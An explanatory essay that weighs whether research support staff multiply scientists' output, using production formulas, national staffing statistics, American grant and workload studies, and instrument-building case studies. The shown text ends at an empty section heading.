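# Do Research Support Staff Multiply the Output of the Scientists They Work With?

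## What research support is, and three meanings of "multiply"

Research support staff help carry out research without leading it. They include technicians, research assistants, staff scientists, research engineers, research managers and operations staff. They work alongside a lead scientist, who sets a project's questions and is responsible for its results. Funders usually call this person the principal investigator. People who run and fund science disagree about how much support staff add. Some think that a good technician or assistant multiplies a scientist's output. Others think that support staff give useful but limited help, and that the shortage is in judgement about what to study. A laboratory with money for only one salary has to act on one of these views when it decides whom to hire.

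The disagreement is harder to settle than it should be because "multiply" can mean three things: that scientists produce more when they get support staff, that output rises most for the best scientists, or that money spent on support staff adds more output than the same money spent on another scientist. A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the other two.

### Who does what

A technician is a skilled worker who runs experiments, instruments or materials, usually without a doctorate. Lewis and Gospel (2013), in *Technicians under the Microscope*, interviewed academics and technicians in 45 British university departments and found that the title covers several quite different jobs. In a physics workshop, an academic brings a rough sketch of an instrument, and the technician chooses the materials, works out what the tools can do and builds it. The two revise the design together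 as they talk. A technician in a biology group prepares samples, runs the procedure and compiles the readings, and may also order supplies and show new doctoral students how to use the equipment. Other technicians look after a shared machine, such as an electron microscope, and advise its users on preparing samples and interpreting results.

The job used to be broader and humbler. *Keeping the culture alive* (Tansey, 2008) collects the memories of technicians at Britain's National Institute for Medical Research. One of them, Len Ward, started there as a lab boy in 1928. He held animals for injection, made up solutions, helped to build apparatus and dusted the laboratory every morning.

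A research assistant is a junior worker, often a student, who does assigned tasks for a project, such as searching the literature for trials of a drug, entering the results in a spreadsheet, or telephoning survey respondents. A staff scientist is a permanent researcher, usually with a doctorate, who works in someone else's laboratory or in a shared facility. They might spend the morning imaging samples for two research groups and the afternoon fixing an analysis method that a former colleague only half documented.

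A research engineer builds and runs a team's software, models and experiments. A typical morning might involve finding out why last night's simulation crashed and restarting it. A research manager plans and tracks researchers' projects and removes obstacles, without directing the science. For example, a manager might learn in a ten-minute check-in that a project has been waiting a month for ethics approval, then call the committee. Operations staff handle hiring, purchasing, money, offices, events and compliance. They send visa letters, chase late reagents and close grant accounts.

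Doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate) do much of the same work as support staff, especially at the bench. But the laboratory is also training them to lead, so part of what they produce appears later and elsewhere. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, matched American university payrolls to biomedical publications. They found that 53% of postdocs' papers and 60% of graduate students' papers appeared after the laboratory's last payment to them, compared with 32.5% for faculty. Comparing a technician with a doctoral student on this year's papers alone therefore leaves out much of what the student is expected to contribute. It also leaves out the technician's role in keeping skills in the laboratory, since a student who has learnt a technique will soon go and the technician may stay for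 decades.

### How many there are

The standard definitions come from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the guide that national statistical offices follow when they count research workers. It divides them into three classes. Researchers conceive or create new knowledge. Technicians and equivalent staff do scientific and technical tasks, normally under a researcher's supervision. Other supporting staff include craftsmen, secretaries, clerks and administrators who serve research projects directly. People are classed by the tasks they do, not by job title, doctorate or length of service, so an experienced technician who does a researcher's work on a project counts as a researcher.

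| Country and year | Research personnel | Researchers | Technical staff and assistants | Other support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2022 | 785,420 | 61.9% | 23.3% | 14.8% | BMFTR |
| Germany, universities only, 2022 | 159,261 | 77.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | BMFTR |
| Spain, 2024 | 295,290 | 62.4% | 37.6% with other support | | INE |
| Spain, higher education only, 2024 | 103,540 | 78.8% | 21.2% with other support | | INE |
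| Japan, March 2025 | 1,145,900 | 79.7% | 11.7% | 8.6% | 総務省 |

The German rows use BMFTR's *FuE-Personal nach Personalgruppen und Sektoren* (2025), a table from the federal research ministry, and the Spanish rows use INE's *Estadística sobre Actividades de I+D* (2025), from the national statistics institute. The source for Japan is 総務省's *2025年（令和７年）科学技術研究調査 結果の概要* (2025), the yearly research survey of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Germany and Spain have about six support workers for every ten researchers, and Japan has about two and a half. Part of this gap comes from how the countries count staff. Germany and Spain count full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one, whereas 総務省 counts everyone at a university as one person, including professors who spend much of the week teaching. Japan's 912,800 researchers fall to 703,400 when weighted by the time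 they spend on research.

Universities in both European countries look thinly supported, with researchers making up roughly four in five research personnel. This is partly because the OECD advises statistical offices to count doctoral students engaged in research as researchers, and these students do much of a university's bench work. The same rules also count managers who plan the scientific side of other people's work as researchers. They exclude central administration, so an accountant in the general accounts office who handles the budgets of five research teams isn't counted as research personnel, although one who works for a single team is. Official figures therefore undercount support as most laboratories would understand it.

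The number of support workers per scientist has fallen in the places with long enough data to show a trend. Germany had 74 support workers per 100 researchers in 2007 and 62 in 2022, according to BMFTR's *FuE-Personal nach Personengruppen (in Vollzeitäquivalenten)*. Lewis and Gospel report from national staff records that the number of academics per technician in British universities rose between 2003/04 and 2009/10, from 3.7 to 4.8 in physics and from 2.9 to 3.4 in the biosciences.

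American payroll records show more about single laboratories than national totals do. Sattari and colleagues had records from 72 campuses of everyone paid at least partly from grants by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. They treated all of one lead scientist's grants in one year as one laboratory. The average laboratory had $362,198 of NIH money and paid 9.3 people, but the time charged to the grants added up to only 1.9 full-time workers, so most of those people worked on the grants only part-time. Wages made up 68% of direct spending. When a laboratory's funding rose by $100,000, three-quarters of the additional direct spending went on people. The largest additions in full-time terms were research staff and faculty, but technical, clinical and other staff grew faster in percentage terms. Laboratories with more money therefore rely more on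 professional staff, rather than simply taking on more students.

### Three claims and two formulas

To distinguish the three meanings of "multiply", let Y be a laboratory's output, S the time its scientists spend on research, and L the amount of support. The marginal product of support is the extra output from one more unit of L with S held fixed.

The simplest possibility is additive:

Y = p·S + q·L

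Here p is the output from a unit of scientists' time and q is the output from a unit of support. The marginal product of support is q, whoever the scientist is. An assistant who codes interviews at a steady rate fits this description fairly well, since the rate is the same for a brilliant sociologist as for a dull one. The two inputs are substitutes, so a laboratory that loses some scientists' time can make up the output with enough extra support.

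The alternative is multiplicative:

Y = A·S^a·L^b

A stands for everything else that makes the laboratory productive, including the lead scientist's talent. The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1 and give percentage effects, so 1% more support raises output by about b%. The marginal product of support is now b·Y/L. Because this is proportional to Y, anything else that raises output, such as a better scientist or more of the scientist's time, also raises the value of the next technician. Economists call such inputs complements.

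Suppose b is 0.2 and a laboratory doubles its support staff. Output rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%. A scientist who was producing two papers a year would produce 0.3 more, and one who was producing six would produce 0.9 more. Under the additive formula, both would gain the same amount. A 15% gain is a good deal less than the word "multiplier" suggests, and the next 15% would require adding twice as many staff, because the laboratory would have to double again from a larger base.

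Both formulas imply the first claim, that support raises output at all, as long as q and b are above zero. Even solid evidence that laboratories with a technician publish more therefore cannot show which formula is correct.

They differ on the second claim, that the gain is larger for a more productive scientist. Testing it requires comparing the effect of support on strong and weak scientists, and the result depends on the units. Suppose a strong scientist publishes three times as many papers as a weak one, and support raises the output of both by 15%. A table in percentages will seem to show that talent makes no difference, even though the strong scientist gains three times as many papers. Equal percentage gains are what we should expect if support and talent are complements.

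The third claim is that a pound or dollar spent on support yields more than one spent on another scientist. Under either formula, this depends on wages. In the additive case, support yields more if q divided by a support worker's wage exceeds p divided by a scientist's wage. In the multiplicative case, it yields more if the laboratory's spending on support divided by its spending on scientists is below b/a, so the answer depends on the staff the laboratory already has.

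Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.2, and a scientist costs twice as much as a technician. For the same money, a laboratory with four scientists and one technician can hire two more technicians, which raises output by 25%, or a fifth scientist, which raises it by 14%. If the laboratory already has four technicians, hiring two more raises output by only 8%, while hiring a scientist still raises it by 14%. So even if support staff complement talent in every laboratory, many laboratories could gain more by hiring a scientist next. The talent term A does not affect this comparison because it scales both gains equally.

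Neither formula is very reliable when staffing is far from ordinary levels. The multiplicative formula implies that a scientist with no support produces nothing, but many mathematicians do research without support staff. The additive formula implies that enough technicians could run a laboratory without a scientist.

One reason to expect technicians and scientists to be complements at the bench is that they know different things. Lewis and Gospel found that projects needed both the academics' knowledge of theory and the technicians' knowledge of materials and instrument quirks, which the academics did not fully share. This evidence comes from interviews about how the work is divided and does not provide an estimate of b.

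### When the help consists of hours

Much support works in another way, by giving the scientist time back. Suppose a scientist works a 50-hour week, with 20 hours for research and the rest for teaching, forms and orders. If an assistant takes over 10 hours of the paperwork, research time rises to 30 hours. Output would rise to 1.5 times what it was if it grew in proportion to research time, but it may not.

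That follows only if hours are the bottleneck, meaning that a shortage of hours limits output no matter how much of the other inputs the scientist has. If output depends on hours with the exponent a = 0.6 used above, the gain is 1.5^0.6, or about 28%. If the limit is instead something like one day a week on a shared microscope, the extra 10 hours may add nothing to output. The limit could also be good ideas, which might or might not come faster with more time to think. The 1.5 is therefore best treated as a ceiling for this kind of help, unless the help also makes the other 20 hours more productive by sparing the scientist interruptions.

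The assistant in this example is both a substitute and a complement. The assistant substitutes for the scientist by doing the forms, and complements the scientist's research by freeing an hour for it, which a better scientist gets more out of. Much of the talk of support as a multiplier seems to rest on this second effect, which holds only to the extent that the scientist spends the freed time on research.

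### What counts as output

Most studies count papers, which are easy to count and come with dates and authors' names. But a count treats a minor note and a major discovery alike, and it misses data sets, software, trained people and results that nobody writes up. It also depends heavily on which papers are included, and two reasonable rules can give very different results. Sattari and colleagues estimated that $100,000 of additional funding led to about 0.8 more papers when they counted everything written by anyone the laboratory had employed, but 0.12 more when they counted only papers that acknowledged the laboratory's grants.

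The value of support staff is better judged by the output of the scientists they help than by the number of papers they sign themselves. Tansey, trying to trace technicians, found that they were often not even thanked in papers they had contributed to. Practice has since loosened somewhat. In about half of the departments that Lewis and Gospel visited, interviewees said that a technician who had made a substantial contribution might become an author. But in the American payroll data, where the people in a laboratory together published about 27 papers a year, faculty were authors on 20 of these, and technical, clinical and other non-research staff on fewer than one.

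Citations, the number of later papers that refer to a given paper, are a rough measure of its influence. They take years to build up, differ greatly between fields, and are higher for fashionable topics and well-known authors. Ratios that compare a paper with others in its field reduce some of these problems. Using one such ratio, Sattari and colleagues found that more funding barely changed the average influence of a laboratory's papers, so the additional papers were neither noticeably better nor worse.

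A third measure counts only papers in a short list of top journals. This is closer to what scientists value, but it counts few papers and depends on editors' tastes. The choice of measure matters because support could plausibly raise one and not another. More support staff may well lead to more papers, but it is less obvious that they lead to more original ones.

### Why comparing laboratories is not enough

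Suppose that laboratories with more support staff publish more per scientist. The staff may be the cause. It may also be that better scientists win more money and hire more staff with it, and would have published more anyway. This distortion is selection, and it makes support look more effective than it is. (It can run the other way, if a department sends its spare technician to whoever is struggling.)

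Sattari and colleagues found evidence of selection in a study of funding rather than staff. They related each laboratory's papers in a given year to its funding in that year, the three years before and the three years after. Money that arrives in 2015 cannot have caused papers published in 2012, so a link between papers and later funding suggests that the comparison reflects something other than funding's effect on papers. In a plain comparison across laboratories, papers were strongly linked to later funding and weakly linked to earlier funding, mostly because productive laboratories attracted grants. The researchers then compared each laboratory only with itself in other years, a method known as fixed effects, which removes every lasting difference between lead scientists. Later funding now had little to do with earlier papers, and the 0.8 additional papers per $100,000 came after the money,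 more than half of them in the third year.

Fixed effects cannot remove differences that change over time. A scientist with a promising new idea may attract a grant and a technician in the same year, and the breakthrough would look like the technician's doing. Sattari and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out for funding. Their estimate also cannot isolate the effect of support staff, because a bigger grant buys both people and materials and may spare the scientist from writing the next proposal.

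A natural experiment can avoid this selection problem. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes some scientists' support for reasons unrelated to how good they are. For example, a university might close a workshop to balance its budget, or a funder might assign assistants by lottery. If the output of the scientists who lost or gained help then diverges from that of similar colleagues whose support didn't change, selection can't explain the difference. Such events are rare, and even a clean one shows only the effect of the particular change that occurred. Suddenly losing an experienced technician disrupts work in progress, so it can reduce output more than hiring a new one increases it. Follow-up time also matters. If support affects output as slowly as funding does, the effect takes three years to appear in print, and a study that follows scientists for two years will miss most of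 it.

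## The case that support staff multiply scientists' output

In 2025 *Nature* published a comment titled *Want to supercharge your science? Turn to technicians*. Many people who work in laboratories agree. Kelly Vere, who directs technical skills and strategy at the University of Nottingham, writes in *Expert perspectives* that academic colleagues "cannot operate without us". Ian Williams, a professor of environmental science at Southampton, argues in *What established academics can learn from technical staff* (2026) that research groups do better work faster when they treat technicians and software engineers as strategic partners.

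These claims rest on the argument that modern projects need more skills than one person can have, yet universities still expect the lead scientist to supply most of them. In the blog essay *Beyond the Romantic Vision of the Scientist* (2026), a specialist in analysing microscope images argues that biologists who try to cover everything from cell cultures to deep learning become the bottleneck in their own research. Support staff could relieve that bottleneck by freeing the scientist's time, doing specialised tasks better, keeping skills that trainees would take away with them, and building tools that many projects use.

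### Freeing the scientist's time

A scientist who wins a grant also has to buy supplies, manage staff, track spending, get approval for work on animals or patients, and report to the funder. An assistant could help with these tasks, but how much research that would add depends on how long the tasks take, how much of the work someone else could do, and what the scientist does with the freed time.

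The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of American research institutions and federal agencies that tries to cut grant paperwork, has surveyed scientists about all three. For the *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014), it emailed 53,428 lead scientists on federally funded projects and analysed 13,453 replies. On average, respondents reported spending 58% of their time on those projects on active research and 42% on work that the grants required, the same split as in a 2005 survey of 6,295 scientists.

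Support staff could not take over all of that 42%. More than half of it is writing proposals and reports, and some of that writing is scientific work, such as deciding what to study and how. Purchasing, budgets, personnel, approvals and compliance took about 19%.

Schneider and colleagues also asked how much time skilled help would save. The typical answer was 27% of the time spent on requirements, which would reduce their share from 42% to 31%. A quarter of respondents expected to save a tenth or less, while a fifth expected to save more than half. Scientists with heavy compliance loads, such as those working with both human and animal subjects, expected to save the most.

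The survey report gives the saving as roughly four hours a week in its summary and just over five in its main text. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the survey's other averages. Respondents spent half their working time on research, and 73% of that on federal projects. In a 50-hour week, that is about 18 hours of federal research time, and requirements take up fewer than eight of those hours. Saving 27% of eight hours would free about two hours a week.

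The percentages imply that active research on these projects would rise by about a fifth, from 58% to 69% of the time spent on them. If output depends on hours with an exponent of 0.6, as in the earlier example, it would rise by about 11%. But this assumes that every freed hour goes into research. In the 1990s the Partnership asked more than 2,500 faculty what they had done with the time saved when federal agencies relaxed some grant rules. They said 90% went to scholarly activity and 73% of that directly to research, so research got about two-thirds of the time saved. On that basis the gain in output falls to about 8%. Some faculty expected other paperwork to take up much of the freed time.

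These are all scientists' own estimates. Only 26% of those invited to the 2012 survey gave usable answers, and people who resent paperwork were probably more likely to respond. Still, even a gain of a few per cent could make the help good value. If an assistant paid half the scientist's hourly rate needs the same two hours to do the work, the cost is about 2% of the scientist's salary. But one full-time assistant would then have to serve about twenty scientists and learn enough about each one's grants to be useful.

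### Doing one task every day

Specialists can also do some tasks better than the scientist could, and sharing a specialist saves training time. Suppose a procedure takes 40 hours to learn and 5 hours to run, and each of twenty scientists needs it three times a year. If they all learn it and do their own runs, they spend 1,100 hours in the first year. One specialist who learns it and does all sixty runs spends 340. With only two scientists, the totals are 110 and 70 hours, and the 40 hours saved would hardly justify hiring anyone. The argument is therefore much stronger for a specialist whom many groups share than for one in every laboratory.

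Support staff also get better results because they have more practice. Terri Westlake, a scientific glass-blower at Oxford, told Times Higher Education that many academics have dismal practical skills (*Unsung heroes who help science's wild ideas take flight*). Pedersen and Holcombe (2026), in *Science runs on invisible labour—and thank-yous aren’t enough*, describe a university employee with a doctorate who maintains brain-imaging equipment and advises researchers on experimental design. Unlike a scientist who scans volunteers once every two years, someone in that job sees dozens of studies a year and knows which designs have failed before. Advice that prevents one worthless study may save more time than a year of routine help.

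Specialists can also test new equipment before anyone depends on it. VIB, a life-sciences institute in Belgium, set up a "Tech Watch" team in 2008 to find and try out new techniques, sometimes before they reach the market. In *Can you keep up?*, VIB staff say the team has given the institute a competitive advantage. They are assessing their own programme, but the reasoning is sound, because if one team finds that a machine doesn't work, forty laboratories can avoid buying it.

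Williams argues that research software engineers, who build and maintain scientific code, reduce errors by testing code in small parts and recording every change. Much of this benefit would not show up in a count of papers. A laboratory that adopts these habits might publish the same number of papers with fewer mistakes, or even publish fewer papers if the tests expose a false result before publication.

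### Keeping skills in the laboratory

Doctoral students and postdocs often take what they know with them when they leave. Eleanor McKay, then a new postdoc at the University of Lausanne, complained in a 2024 interview for *First person* that doctoral students spend months getting routine methods to work because the people who mastered them have been promoted to offices, where they write grants and papers, and nobody is there to train the students. McKay wants more staff scientists and thinks their experience is "more than worth" the extra cost.

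The same problem affects software. In *Expanding Pathways for Career Research Scientists in Academia* (2022), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Thompson and Chapin say that promising projects often wither when the student who wrote the code graduates. The next student inherits thousands of lines that only the author understood, and may find it quicker to start again.

The value of keeping staff permanently depends on the skills a laboratory loses when someone leaves. Suppose a technique takes a year to learn. A student who stays for five years is competent for 80% of that time, and a technician who stays for twenty is competent for 95%. The technician therefore provides about a fifth more skilled time per year of employment, an advantage that a modest difference in pay would cancel. Teaching could add more. If the technician halves the learning time of five students, the laboratory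 gains two and a half years of skilled work. The gain is largest when nobody else knows the technique and the laboratory would otherwise have to rediscover it.

Laboratories can also pass on skills without permanent staff, through overlapping trainees. *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities* reports interviews with 32 doctoral students in Britain and the United States, 26 of whom said they learnt their techniques mainly from postdocs or more senior students. This is less reliable in a small group, where the only person who knows a method may leave before a successor arrives. Permanent staff should therefore matter most in small laboratories, although these are the least able to afford them.

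### Building tools that many projects use

Building tools is the mechanism that best fits the word "multiply", because a program or an instrument can help any number of projects, while an hour of an assistant's time helps one project once. Suppose a tool costs F to build and saves each project v, after the cost of adapting it. With n projects, the net gain is n·v − F, which grows as more projects adopt the tool. In the multiplicative formula, a widely used tool raises A, the general productivity term, in every laboratory that has it.

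The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 22 laboratories that mapped neural activity across the mouse brain, is a recent example from neuroscience. Its engineers built a common system to collect the data, process them in one way and send them back to the members, because recordings are of little use together if each group processes them differently. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience needs a career path for software engineers*, the engineers who lead this work say that the map "would not have been possible without our core engineers". They say the system also sped up more than 30 smaller projects, because scientists could reuse its methods and data.

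The claim about the map is easy to believe, since somebody had to make the data comparable. The claim about the smaller projects matters more for whether engineers multiply output, but is harder to assess. The engineers do not estimate how much time each project saved, and they are arguing for more jobs like their own. Some of the projects may also have owed more to the data than to the software.

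The second case is a microscope. Janelia, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's research campus in Virginia, has about twenty support teams. Its instrument team includes optical and mechanical engineers, a machine-shop manager and a technician. One of the engineers, Daniel Flickinger, began working full-time on instruments for the neuroscientist Karel Svoboda's laboratory in 2006 and moved to Janelia with it. He later designed all the optics and the critical mechanical parts of a new two-photon microscope, a type that uses laser light to make fluorescent cells glow inside living tissue. The microscope covers a field five millimetres across, according to Janelia's *2 Photon Random Access Mesoscope*, so it can record from brain regions that are far apart. No lens on the market could do this, so Flickinger designed new ones.

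According to Flickinger's biography on the Janelia website, 12 outside laboratories promptly built copies of the mesoscope, with help from a workshop the team ran. The manufacturer Thorlabs then sold about 21 more by 2023. Flickinger is also the second of four authors on the paper that introduced the instrument, Sofroniew and colleagues' *A large field of view two-photon mesoscope with subcellular resolution*. Flickinger's design thus reached more than thirty laboratories, far more than one engineer could have served in person.

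Scientists may not need a permanent engineering team to get such an instrument. A university group led by a researcher named Smith built its own large-field microscope and published the engineering details without a patent. Wiley Industry News (2022) reports that a laboratory at Boston University has modified the design and that two companies have sold systems based on it. Janelia's engineers may have built their microscope sooner or better than a group without them would have, but the instrument's success alone can't show how much difference they made.

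The third case comes from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where the work took decades. Cryo-electron microscopy reveals the structure of biological molecules by freezing them in a thin layer of ice and passing electrons through it. The specimen has to stay below −180°C and almost perfectly still. According to the laboratory, early specimen holders blurred anything finer than 5 to 10 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), but scientists needed to see detail of about 3 ångströms. Boiling coolant and sound in the room shook the holder, and parts that were still cooling made the image drift for minutes.

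The laboratory began developing its own holders in 1983. By 1991 it had a prototype that performed as well at 3.4 ångströms as an ordinary holder did at room temperature, and Oxford Instruments turned the design into a product. The method later transformed structural biology, and Richard Henderson, who worked on the holder, shared the 2017 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his part in it.

This case supports the point that patient work on a dull component can open up a field, but it is weaker evidence about support staff. Henderson was the first author of the paper on the new holder, so a leading scientist did some of the engineering. Better detectors, microscope optics, sample preparation and software also helped. Jacques Dubochet, who shared the prize, did pioneering work on freezing specimens at another laboratory, using a type of holder that had been on sale since 1962. The division of labour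 is clearer in the Cambridge laboratory's current project, in which Chris Russo leads development of a new cold stage and Bob Morrison is its chief designer.

### Why success stories mislead

People retell these cases because they turned out well. The Cambridge laboratory attracts attention partly because its work had won eleven Nobel Prizes by 2017, and Labmate Online's *MRC Scientist Wins 2017 Nobel Prize in Chemistry* repeats its nickname, "the Nobel Prize factory". But it also recruits exceptional scientists, and a laboratory with equally good workshops and ordinary scientists might have produced nothing anyone would write about today.

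Aaron and Chew (2025), who write from Janelia, report in *De-risking transformative microscopy technologies for broad adoption* that only a small portion of the new microscopes of the past twenty years have come into wide use. If one instrument in twenty reaches 33 outside laboratories, as the Janelia microscope did, and the other nineteen reach one each, the average is 2.6, far fewer than a funder would expect from the Janelia microscope alone.

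A success can still show that a mechanism works and how. The microscope needed lenses that nobody sold, and the specimen holder needed years of work on vibration. A scientist working alone might never have overcome either obstacle. Estimating the usual return would also require data on tools that nobody adopted and laboratories that managed without engineers.

### Why laboratories don't already hire more

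Advocates say that support staff are good value, but that funding and employment rules discourage laboratories from hiring more of them. Thompson and Chapin describe a "research scientist tax" in American grants. The National Science Foundation gives credit for training students, so a scientist who asks for one experienced researcher instead of two or three students risks a lower score. Schneider and colleagues add that changes in accounting rules stopped most scientists from using grant money to have departmental staff do their paperwork.

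Short grants also make permanent jobs risky. One respondent to the University of Maine's *UM Faculty Survey on Research Support Needs* (2012) called it extremely difficult to run a research programme without at least one technician on secure funding. Otherwise, scientists have to hire and dismiss people as grants start and end. According to The Transmitter, university pay scales have no place for a software engineer with fifteen years' experience and no doctorate, and many universities require a lead scientist to employ the engineer, which makes it hard to share one between projects.

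To address these complaints, The Transmitter's contributors want universities to employ engineers in central groups, as Princeton, Janelia and University College London do. Janelia's group bills by the hour, which gives laboratories some reason to consider whether another hour is worth the price. Thompson and Chapin want the National Science Foundation to pay for at least one research software engineer for every three graduate students in the laboratories it selects. They also propose grants of five to seven years for laboratories that a professor and a career research scientist run together.

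A workshop of about 80 people at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reached a similar view for different reasons. *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US* (Kimble, Bement and colleagues, 2015) recommends more staff scientists, and asks the National Institutes of Health to pay the extra cost when one replaces a trainee. Its main reason is that too many postdocs are competing for too few faculty jobs. More staff posts would give some of them a career and make laboratories less dependent on trainees. That could justify the policy even if output stayed the same, but it isn't evidence that output would rise. The participants agreed that good data on the research workforce were badly lacking.

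Funding rules may well keep support staffing below its most productive level. But the preference for students is partly deliberate, because funders want trained people as well as papers. Thompson and Chapin say that senior researchers are "far more scientifically productive" than graduate students, but they don't estimate the difference. By their account, a career scientist costs two or three times as much as a student, and so would have to add two or three times as much to justify the cost, or more if the funder also values the training.

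## The case that support only adds, or that judgement is what is scarce

Most sceptics accept that support staff are useful. Some think support is an ordinary input, like floor space or reagents, so each addition raises output by less than the last, and a laboratory that loses some can usually make do. Others think science is short of judgement about which questions to ask and what the results mean, so extra staff mostly help carry out the same ideas faster. Still others point to the time support staff take from the scientists they are supposed to help.

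### Support as an ordinary input

Biology would stop without technicians, but a laboratory deciding whether to hire a second one only needs to know how much that person would add to its output. Kelly Vere's remark that academics cannot operate without technicians may therefore be true, but it is little help in deciding whom to hire next.

The same reasoning applies when someone leaves. Suppose a technician who spends 30 hours a week preparing samples resigns, and a doctoral student can do the same work in 40. The laboratory loses 40 hours a week of the student's time, but it can still run the experiments that need the samples. The technician's work can't be worth more than what the laboratory would give up under the next-best arrangement.

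Laboratories seem to have plenty of substitutes for support staff. Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014), in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, observe that graduate students and postdocs do the great majority of American biomedical research. In Britain, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked 398 lead scientists in biology about the members of their groups. The average group had 7.3 members, including the lead scientist, but only half a technician.

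Advocates of support would reply that the student can take over in 40 hours a week only if someone still knows the technique. Whether anyone does depends on how much of the work people have written down or taught to others, which probably varies a lot between techniques.

Economists often assume that workers are paid according to their productivity, as Sattari and colleagues do when they interpret laboratories' wage bills. If that is right, a technician on half a scientist's salary adds about half as much, so a dollar spent on either adds about the same. The usual justification is that if technicians added more per dollar, laboratories would hire more of them until the advantage disappeared. But this requires laboratories to be free to hire whom they like, and the grant rules and pay scales that advocates complain about suggest that they often aren't.

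There is better evidence for diminishing returns. Cook and colleagues found that a group twice as large as another published about 48% more papers over five years. Alberts and colleagues also believe that returns per dollar eventually fall, and they welcomed the NIH's decision to look harder at laboratories before raising their direct funding above a million dollars a year. The multiplicative formula also has diminishing returns, so they don't refute the multiplier view. The disagreement is about how large the gain is and how easily a laboratory could get it some other way.

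### What permanent staff cost

If permanent staff cost more than trainees (doctoral students and postdocs), a laboratory with a fixed budget has to shrink to employ them. *The costs and benefits of a modified biomedical science workforce* (Schaller, 2021) quantifies this using American starting pay and benefits for each job and the publications of people who held personal NIH awards. The last two columns below show the number of papers divided by the cost. In biology, the first author of a paper is usually the person who did most of the work.

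| Position | Yearly cost | Papers a year | Papers per $100,000 | First-author papers per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student, tuition left out | $33,639 | 1.37 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Doctoral student, tuition included | $52,055 | 1.37 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Postdoc | $64,194 | 1.57 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Staff scientist | $102,034 | 3.02 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

At these rates, a laboratory with two postdocs and four students spends about $263,000 a year on them, excluding tuition. If it replaces the postdocs with two staff scientists on the same budget, it can afford fewer than two students, and the group shrinks from six people to fewer than four.

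Whether that is a bad deal depends on which papers count. Staff scientists do worst on first-author papers, and Schaller concludes that a laboratory that values these has no incentive to hire staff scientists. When all papers count, they do better than postdocs. They also do better than students if tuition is included, but the university often pays that, so the lead scientist may ignore it and make the choice that is cheapest for the laboratory, even if it costs the university more.

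These figures are less reliable than they look. The paper counts in the staff scientist row mostly come from postdocs with a competitive award meant to help them become independent. Schaller used them as stand-ins because few staff scientists had awards. The 84 who did had published 5.5 papers each since 2016, against 3.2 for the stand-ins, though the difference could be due to chance. But these staff scientists had written fewer first-author papers than the stand-ins, so Schaller used the postdocs' rate for first-author papers.

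Counting every paper a person has authored also gives each author full credit, which overstates the output of a staff scientist who contributes a little to many projects. But it leaves out the staff scientist's help with papers that don't list them as an author.

The prices are also a problem, because advocates value permanent staff for staying, and staff who stay get pay rises. On the government scale that Schaller used, a staff scientist takes about 18 years to go from the bottom of the starting grade to the top, where the salary is 30% higher.

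Alberts and colleagues report two objections to staff scientists, that they cost more and that some people believe they are less creative and hardworking than trainees. Alberts and colleagues reply that beginners are costly too, because they often need considerable time to become productive. Schaller cites a study that supports this, in which 933 students at the California Institute of Technology published very little at first and peaked at 1.1 to 1.25 papers a year around their thesis defence. If an ordinary student averages one paper a year instead of 1.37, the student's advantage on total papers disappears even with tuition left out. But an ordinary staff scientist might also publish less than the award winners in the table.

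Sundquist and Matthews (2016), in *Staff scientists in the workforce*, also raise the cost of turnover, and say they knew of no rigorous comparison of laboratories staffed in different ways. Alberts and colleagues accept that their proposals would make each unit of research more expensive and laboratories smaller. They think this is worth it because trainees would have better prospects, and scientists would have more time for science and less need to seek several grants.

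### Judgement as the scarce input

Suppose a scientist has three excellent ideas a year, and each takes one person a year to test. With three staff, the laboratory tests them all. A fourth staff member has to work on the scientist's fourth-best idea. If that idea is nearly as good as the others, the extra person is nearly as valuable, but if it is much worse, the laboratory will publish another paper without learning much more. Someone also has to interpret the results, and a lead scientist may be able to think carefully about only a few projects at once.

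Cook and colleagues provide some of the best numbers for the view that lead scientists matter most. They tried to explain why larger groups publish fewer papers per member. One possibility is that large groups are inefficient. Another is that the lead scientist contributes more than anyone else, so that each new member dilutes this contribution. A straight line fitted the data as well as the curves they tried:

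papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the lead scientist)

The line suggests that a lead scientist alone would publish about ten papers and that each additional member adds about two, so one lead scientist adds about as many papers as five other members. Cook and colleagues conclude that a funder will get more papers by paying for more lead scientists with small groups, unless a lead scientist costs more than five times as much as the average postdoc or student. They think this is unlikely in Britain.

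The 10.1 is probably too high. Cook and colleagues recorded the size of each group on a single day but counted papers from the previous five years, so a scientist whose group had recently shrunk would seem to have written many papers almost alone. The average paper also had 9.3 authors, many of them presumably from other groups. Even a correct figure wouldn't show that the lead scientist's contribution is judgement, since it could be experience, contacts or grants.

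The quality of the papers gives a more direct test. If extra staff worked on steadily worse ideas, papers from larger groups should be less influential on average. Cook and colleagues found that they were slightly more influential, with a group twice as large receiving about 9% more citations per paper per year. This counts against the simple version of the scarce-judgement view, but scientists with better ideas attract larger groups, which may hide a decline in quality as staff are added.

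Alberts and colleagues also think original ideas are the hard part. They write that important discoveries take "time for thinking, reading, and talking with peers", and that scientists are losing this time to grant applications and regulations. They want funders to judge scientists more on the overall quality of their work and less on the details of a proposed project. Yet they want laboratories to employ more staff scientists, who could take over some of the laboratory head's administrative work.

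Defenders of the multiplier view mainly reply that judgement takes time, so support can increase the supply of judgement by freeing scientists' time. Support can also improve judgement by making experiments quicker. A scientist who tests ten ideas a year finds out sooner which hunches to distrust than one who tests two.

Universities also cannot easily buy judgement by appointing more lead scientists. Cook and colleagues admit that hiring more of them would probably lower their average quality. If good judgement is rare, the next person a university appoints to lead a group may have much less of it than the present leaders, and the money might do more good as support for the people who already have it. How much more depends on how widely scientists differ in judgement.

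### Supervision and coordination

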